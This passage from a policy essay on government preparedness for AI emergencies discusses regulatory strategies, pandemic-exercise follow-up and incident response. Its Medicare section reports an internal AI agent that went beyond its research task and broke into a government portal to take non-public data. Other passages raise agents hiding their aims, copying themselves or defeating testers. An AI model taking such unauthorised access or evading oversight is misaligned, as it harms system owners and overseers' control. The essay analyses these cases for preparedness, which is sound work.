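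Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies and innovation would be negligible. For reporting, they have a good case. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule, which the government abandoned after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Winter and Bullock estimate that under this rule about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but they were large and already ran the tests. If reporting and audits took two full-time employees, that would be a tenth of the staff at a start-up of 20 but a negligible share at a company of 5,000. The claim therefore depends on a threshold that exempts small developers, and thresholds go out of date. Winter and Bullock also say that audits are a heavier burden than reports and that publication can expose trade secrets. In announcing the essay,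 they acknowledge that some other safety measures slow innovation.

Their claim that governments can be ready in time is weaker. They report that the EU and the United States are struggling to fill important AI posts, partly because companies can pay many times as much. Watney, who supports the strategy and runs public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that the American government's AI testing centre needs about $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the Trump administration has set it. Watney sees essentially no downside to providing the money, but nobody has done so, mostly because of inertia and a lack of political interest. If governments won't make the cheapest and least disputed investment, they are unlikely to make the almost unlimited ones.

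The biologists gained time by pausing the riskiest experiments while they worked out the rules. Under radical optionality, development continues during the preparation, so the approach depends on the government being ready before a dangerous model arrives. If hiring and legislation take three years and the model arrives in two, the government spends a year aware of a danger it can do little about. Winter and Bullock also decline to recommend broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. That is a serious reason, but it leaves a gap, because a well-informed government might still have to wait for a slow legislature before it could stop anything. The minister could fill part of this gap with a narrow power to delay a release for 60 days, which Parliament would have to confirm and a court could review.

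### Three objections to preparing quietly

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless critics make a compelling case that a technology will cause serious harm. He thinks that if officials base policy on the worst case, they will prevent the best cases too, and nobody will see what was lost. A patient harmed by an AI diagnosis can complain to a newspaper, but one who dies because a regulator delayed a better test never learns that it could have existed. In his view, courts and consumer law can deal with harm afterwards, and people learn to live safely with a technology by using it.

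Nuclear power is a strong example for this view. Winter and Bullock, who don't share it, say that overregulation of reactors has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from the pollution of other fuels. But they add that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that AI may turn out to have military uses of similar importance. Thierer does allow precaution against harm that is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so the disagreement is mainly about how much proof to require. "Highly probable" is a demanding standard for something that has never happened, and the 1974 pause would not have met it.

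Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes a more flexible position in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. Ball opposed SB 1047 because regulation locks in its writers' assumptions, but said publicly that models able to reflect and correct their own mistakes would be a reason to reconsider. OpenAI released such a model, o1, in September 2024, and Ball later supported SB 53. A reader replied that waiting also limits future options, because a good law may be harder to pass once AI becomes a bitter political issue.

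People who want immediate, strict limits on AI think waiting for evidence is a mistake. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers normally make things safe by learning from failures, and that this won't work for an AI far more capable than people, because the first failure could leave no one to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems can't show that a stronger one is safe, since the danger begins when a system can defeat its testers. Extinction would permanently end the benefits of AI that a delay would only postpone. If this is right, a government that spends three years building up its capacity may never get the chance to use it.

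Winter and Bullock reply that a ban in democracies might only give authoritarian states the lead, and that powerful AI could also prevent catastrophes such as pandemics. They add that a worldwide ban is unrealistic in the near future. Political obstacles don't refute the argument for a ban. The harder problem for supporters is how anyone would learn enough to lift the ban. Biologists could study dangerous DNA in a P4 laboratory during the restrictions, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no laboratory could safely hold the AI system people would most need to study.

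Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for putting much more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of the transformation will depend on how long people and organisations take to change how they work. Their case is strongest where rules can't control the source of the danger. A hospital with separate backups and staff who can work on paper is safer from criminals, foreign models and ordinary software faults. It can take these precautions without permission or information from an AI company, and building resilience this way doesn't restrict researchers.

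Their position depends on damage arriving slowly enough, or in small enough pieces, for people to recover and improve their defences. That is likely for most fraud and most cyber attacks, but doubtful for a system that copies itself faster than people can respond, and they don't rule out that AI will automate AI research. Someone also has to pay for resilience, and hospitals have neglected their backups for years.

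### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

Two economic models show why informed people can disagree about how quickly to adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Society learns over time whether the new technology is harmful. If it is, the damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become, and some sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

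The best policy in this model is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, because other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough, since a mistake in a power station does more damage than one in a music app.

Faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption. Suppose a hospital adopts an AI system that it can't later remove. The system's productivity is 1 this year, and a disaster in five years would cause a loss of ten times its productivity at that point. If productivity grows by 10 percent a year, the loss is about 16. If it grows by 50 percent, the loss is about 76. The later gains grow too, but a hospital that waits until the danger is clearer can still get them. It gives up only the early gains, which are the smallest, and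 avoids being stuck with the system when the possible loss is largest.

Joshua Gans replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they learn as time passes, whether or not many people use the technology. If regulators instead learn mainly from real use, slow adoption also delays the discovery of problems, so faster adoption can be better. In the Utah example, a review of 250 prescriptions would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000, while 5,000 prescriptions would almost certainly include at least one such error. Gans finds that the case for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse their decision to adopt.

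The minister can't use either model to work out how quickly to go, because nobody has measured how likely the harm is or how fast people would learn about it. But comparing the models shows that the answer depends on whether use would reveal the harm while people could still undo it. For a program that writes up doctors' notes, it probably would, because mistakes show up in individual records and the hospital can stop using the program. Gans's argument therefore applies, and a broad trial makes sense. For an agent that might hide its aims until it controls many systems, early use could be falsely reassuring, so Acemoglu and Lensman's caution fits better.

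Open-weight models are a difficult case because people learn about them by using them, but by then the developer can't withdraw them. The draft rule could require the developer of a highly capable open-weight model to offer it as a closed service for several months before publishing the weights. Researchers and companies could use the model during that time, and the developer could still shut it down. Government testers would also need a copy without safeguards during those months, because criminals would remove the safeguards once the weights were published.

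## Turning results into plans that are carried out

The minister now has a draft rule, some hedges and a list of gaps from her exercises. None of this protects a hospital until particular people act on it, and governments often don't get that far. Britain drew 22 detailed lessons from a large pandemic exercise in 2016. By June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, it had completed eight of them.

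### From notes to a list of jobs

The organisers write the after-action report first, while people still remember what happened. It should keep what the players did apart from the organisers' explanation of it, so that a reader who rejects the explanation can still use the record. Each finding then needs an owner, a budget and a date. "Improve coordination" is useless as an action because nobody could say when it was finished. With invented details, part of the minister's list might look like this:

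| Finding | Owner | Budget | Deadline | Proof that the gap has closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the legal power to order a hospital to disconnect | The ministry's chief lawyer | Existing staff | Draft clause in 3 months | The power is in force |
| Hospitals couldn't reach the ministry at night | Head of the emergency centre | £300,000 a year | 6 weeks | Staff answer an unannounced call at 3 a.m. |
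| Nobody knew how long wards could work on paper | Chief nurse | £2 million | 6 months | Two wards do it for a full day |

Officials leave out the last column most often. Without it, an owner can issue guidance and report the job as done. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) describes a "Lessons Matrix" that records whether officials have identified a lesson, put it into practice, and found evidence that something changed. Scotland also planned a "Cold Case" review of old debrief reports, to check that somebody had dealt with them. A ministry could run a similar review before it pays for a new exercise.

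If the Treasury refuses the £300,000, the minister should record that she has accepted the risk. Otherwise the action will stay open for years, and everyone will assume that somebody is working on it.

The next step is to write the playbook. For an AI agent loose in hospital networks, it would state the trigger, who can order a disconnection, who stands in for them at night, which law gives them the power, and how to reach the developer. It would also set out how to communicate if email and telephones fail, and the conditions for reconnecting. It should be short enough for a duty officer to read during the emergency. Officials should also practise the shutdown, because a minister who doesn't know how much harm it would do is likely to hesitate.

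Then the ministry repeats the exercise to see whether the gap has closed. It should use a different scenario, since players who remember the first one will do better even if the plan hasn't changed. Two useful measures are the time to recognise an incident, from the first harmful act until somebody responsible understands what it is, and the time to notify, from then until the people who have to act know about it. Officials can shorten both by raising the alarm at everything, so they should also count false alarms. They can also inflate the share of actions completed by splitting one easy job into five.

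### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days they worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. In *Module 1*, the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) reconstructs what officials did with the results.

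The main conclusion was that Britain's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. The health service and social care lacked the means to expand quickly. Participants tended to rely on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans, which is a good reason to have participants use the written plans during exercises.

A committee of ministers discussed pandemic planning in February 2017, but nobody at the meeting mentioned that conclusion. The ministers did ask for work on slowing transmission, and a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took charge of the follow-up. Its work plan left out several topics the ministers had asked for, including whether non-essential workers should stay at home. In August an official warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet between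 November 2018 and November 2019.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. Follow-up often fails in this way, when a minister hears that a board is dealing with a problem and doesn't ask how many of its tasks are finished.

Many witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, for taking staff away from pandemic work. Hallett accepts that it did, but finds that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Two former ministers argued that Yellowhammer also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people whom it could move to the pandemic response. The extra staff may have helped, but they could not replace the social care planning that was still incomplete in June 2020.

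Few people outside central government could press for action. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils and emergency services, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association obtained the report only after another body went to court in 2020. Private care home providers couldn't learn from it either, although the exercise had raised the question of how social care would cope if hospitals moved patients out to free up beds.

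Counting eight of the 22 lessons as completed, or 36 percent, gives every lesson equal weight. One of the eight was a draft emergency bill, which gave the government a starting point for the law that Parliament passed in March 2020. Completing all 22 would still have left a large gap in preparation, because Cygnus didn't give participants a chance to try to stop the virus early. No British exercise before Covid-19 had included mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. The Inquiry's criticism of planning around a single scenario therefore applies to the exercise as well as to the risk register.

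Hallett recommends publishing a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. A single online archive would hold both, so that lessons aren't lost when officials change jobs. The governments of the UK would also hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging its design. Three years is too long between AI exercises, because several generations of models may come out in that time.

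The follow-up to these recommendations has been mixed. Ministers declined to create the independent statutory body that Hallett had called the most important of them (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). The UK Government now tracks its commitments on a dashboard. By June 2025 it had marked as closed the recommendation to report to Parliament on preparedness at least every three years, even though that duty recurs. According to the Scottish Government, the UK Government also promised to publish the findings of Exercise Pegasus, a pandemic exercise held mainly in autumn 2025, in "winter 2026". If that means the end of the year, the report will come about a year after the main sessions.

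### Crimson Contagion

The American government ran its own influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, travellers brought a new strain home from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The designers assumed that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals took part.

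Federal agencies disagreed about which was in charge. States didn't know how to request equipment, and the country couldn't make enough masks or medicines for itself. The health department wrote a draft after-action report in October 2019, and The New York Times published it in March 2020, when the same problems were appearing in the response to Covid-19.

People often cite the two exercises together as warnings that governments ignored. That criticism applies more strongly to Britain, where officials had more than three years to act on Cygnus. American officials had about three months between the draft report and their country's first confirmed Covid-19 case. That was too little time to build a mask factory but enough to decide which agency would lead, so some of the criticism of them is fair.

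Both exercises found real weaknesses before a disaster exposed them, which is good evidence that exercises can diagnose problems. It is much harder to show that they improved the outcome, as with Prussia's war game. The cases were also chosen with hindsight. If an exercise produces 22 lessons, some will probably turn out to be right, and people remember exercises that came before a catastrophe better than exercises about disasters that never happened.

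Officials may act more readily after a real disaster than after an exercise. South Korea built isolation rooms and a large network of laboratories after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and it found and isolated Covid-19 cases quickly in January 2020. Britain knew from an exercise in 2003 that contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment would matter, but it had suffered no comparable outbreak. This single comparison fits the view that experience of harm moves officials more than rehearsal does, but can't prove it.

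### Who would act in an AI emergency

AI exercises have produced several lists of plans that governments should have. Smith and colleagues present their account of Robot Insurgency as an after-action report, and RAND has called for the kind of contingency plans its players wanted. RAND's list names five playbooks, but they will exist only as titles until an official with authority adopts the list, because RAND can't give an American agency a deadline or a budget.

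Narayan, a junior technology minister, was asked in February 2026 how the British government coordinated its preparation for loss of control of AI systems. His reply on 5 March described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems under human direction. Both may make loss of control less likely, but he named no committee, department or official that would coordinate the response if it happened. By October the government was drawing up response plans. Readers can judge these plans by whether they specify who would coordinate the response.

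Mehta, who proposed the bank-style safety metrics, has also designed a process for acting on safety findings. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send reports in a standard form to a government clearing house. Officials there would sort the reports by severity and pass each one to one of four groups, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and stolen or sabotaged models. Each group would already have a playbook for steps such as isolating a network or cutting off an agent's access, so nobody would have to settle during an incident who was responsible. The groups would be independent of the companies whose reports they handled.

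The American version would start as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the agencies Mehta has in mind can compel companies to report. This is a serious limit, since a clearing house can only pass on what it receives. Mehta plans to test the system with exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. These could measure how long a report takes to reach someone who can act on it.

The main international development is a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. Axios reported that the American government announced it in September 2026 after a summit, together with a regular dialogue on AI. Players in Robot Insurgency had wanted a similar back channel. But a channel doesn't guarantee that either side will answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two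 governments could reduce that risk by agreeing which incidents to report, naming people who can speak for each side, and making test calls when nothing is wrong.

### What AI companies rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, October 2026) reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen politically after an AI catastrophe. They thought a cyber attack was the most likely cause, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

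According to Curi, the planning includes looking for weaknesses in worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies expect no regulation to pass before a catastrophe and want to shape the laws that politicians turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios as preparation and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

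Rehearsing the public response is legitimate, because people will need accurate information after an attack and legislators in a hurry can write bad laws. Rehearsing containment is a separate exercise, in which engineers have to find every running copy of an agent, stop it, revoke its passwords, preserve the records and warn the owners of the systems it entered. A company could have an excellent plan for congressional hearings and still take a week to find out where its agent had been. OpenAI's general statement could refer to either exercise, and Curi's report is not evidence that the companies neglect containment.

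The minister could ask each developer for the date and results of its last containment drill, including how long it took to stop all the agents and to list the outside systems they had touched. She should also have her own emergency legislation drafted before a crisis, as the pandemic planners did. Otherwise, the best-prepared draft available when a crisis comes may be one written by the companies it is supposed to regulate.

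### The Medicare breach

A real incident in Australia provides a check on the exercises' findings. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

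Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. They make it possible to apply the measures of success to an actual case:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
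| From the email until staff noticed it | About 36 hours |
| From the email until staff confirmed the weakness in the portal | 5 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It sent its warning at 2.42 a.m. to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff found it the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. Australia's prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) and later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

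The prime minister's department then reviewed the government's part. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also finds that Australia had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks, but that they weren't designed for an incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how novel the breach was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early.

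Two of these problems had already come up in the exercises. Officials in the European sessions depended on a developer's account of the danger and had no threshold for declaring a crisis. The Australian government was even more dependent, because it learned of the breach from the company responsible for it. It also lacked a threshold, so staff handled the email as a routine software weakness while they worked out what had happened.

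The published exercises mostly missed how news of an incident arrives. RAND's players learn from the opening briefing that something serious has happened, which saves time but skips the stage that took 92 days in Australia. The scenarios also opened with an obvious threat. In the Australian case, an agent had gone too far with an ordinary research task inside a company that was willing to cooperate, and there was no visible damage or attacker to catch.

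A severe incident may look minor at first, and the first warning could arrive in the same inbox. The delay is therefore relevant to worst-case exercises, even though a designer could fairly say that they aren't meant to cover minor breaches and that no cabinet would meet to discuss one. The delay would have mattered far more if the agent had been copying itself from one government system to another.

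The table also helps in judging the remedies. PM&C recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the date by which it had recorded the breach, the 29-day reporting delay would have shrunk to three days. The prime minister's office would still have learned of the breach about 66 days after it happened, because most of the delay came before the company had noticed anything. A reporting deadline therefore needs to go with a duty to monitor agents while they are running. The review also recommends exchanging staff with AI companies, which might give a company's security team a contact in government.

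The British minister can test her own part of the route at little expense. One night, without telling the staff, an official writes to the health service's public security address, posing as a fictional foreign developer whose agent has entered a hospital system. The official records when somebody reads the message, when somebody recognises that it concerns an AI agent, and when the minister's office hears about it. If the message takes nine days to reach her office, the ministry can name a person to watch the inbox, agree on what that person should pass upwards, and repeat the test a few months later.
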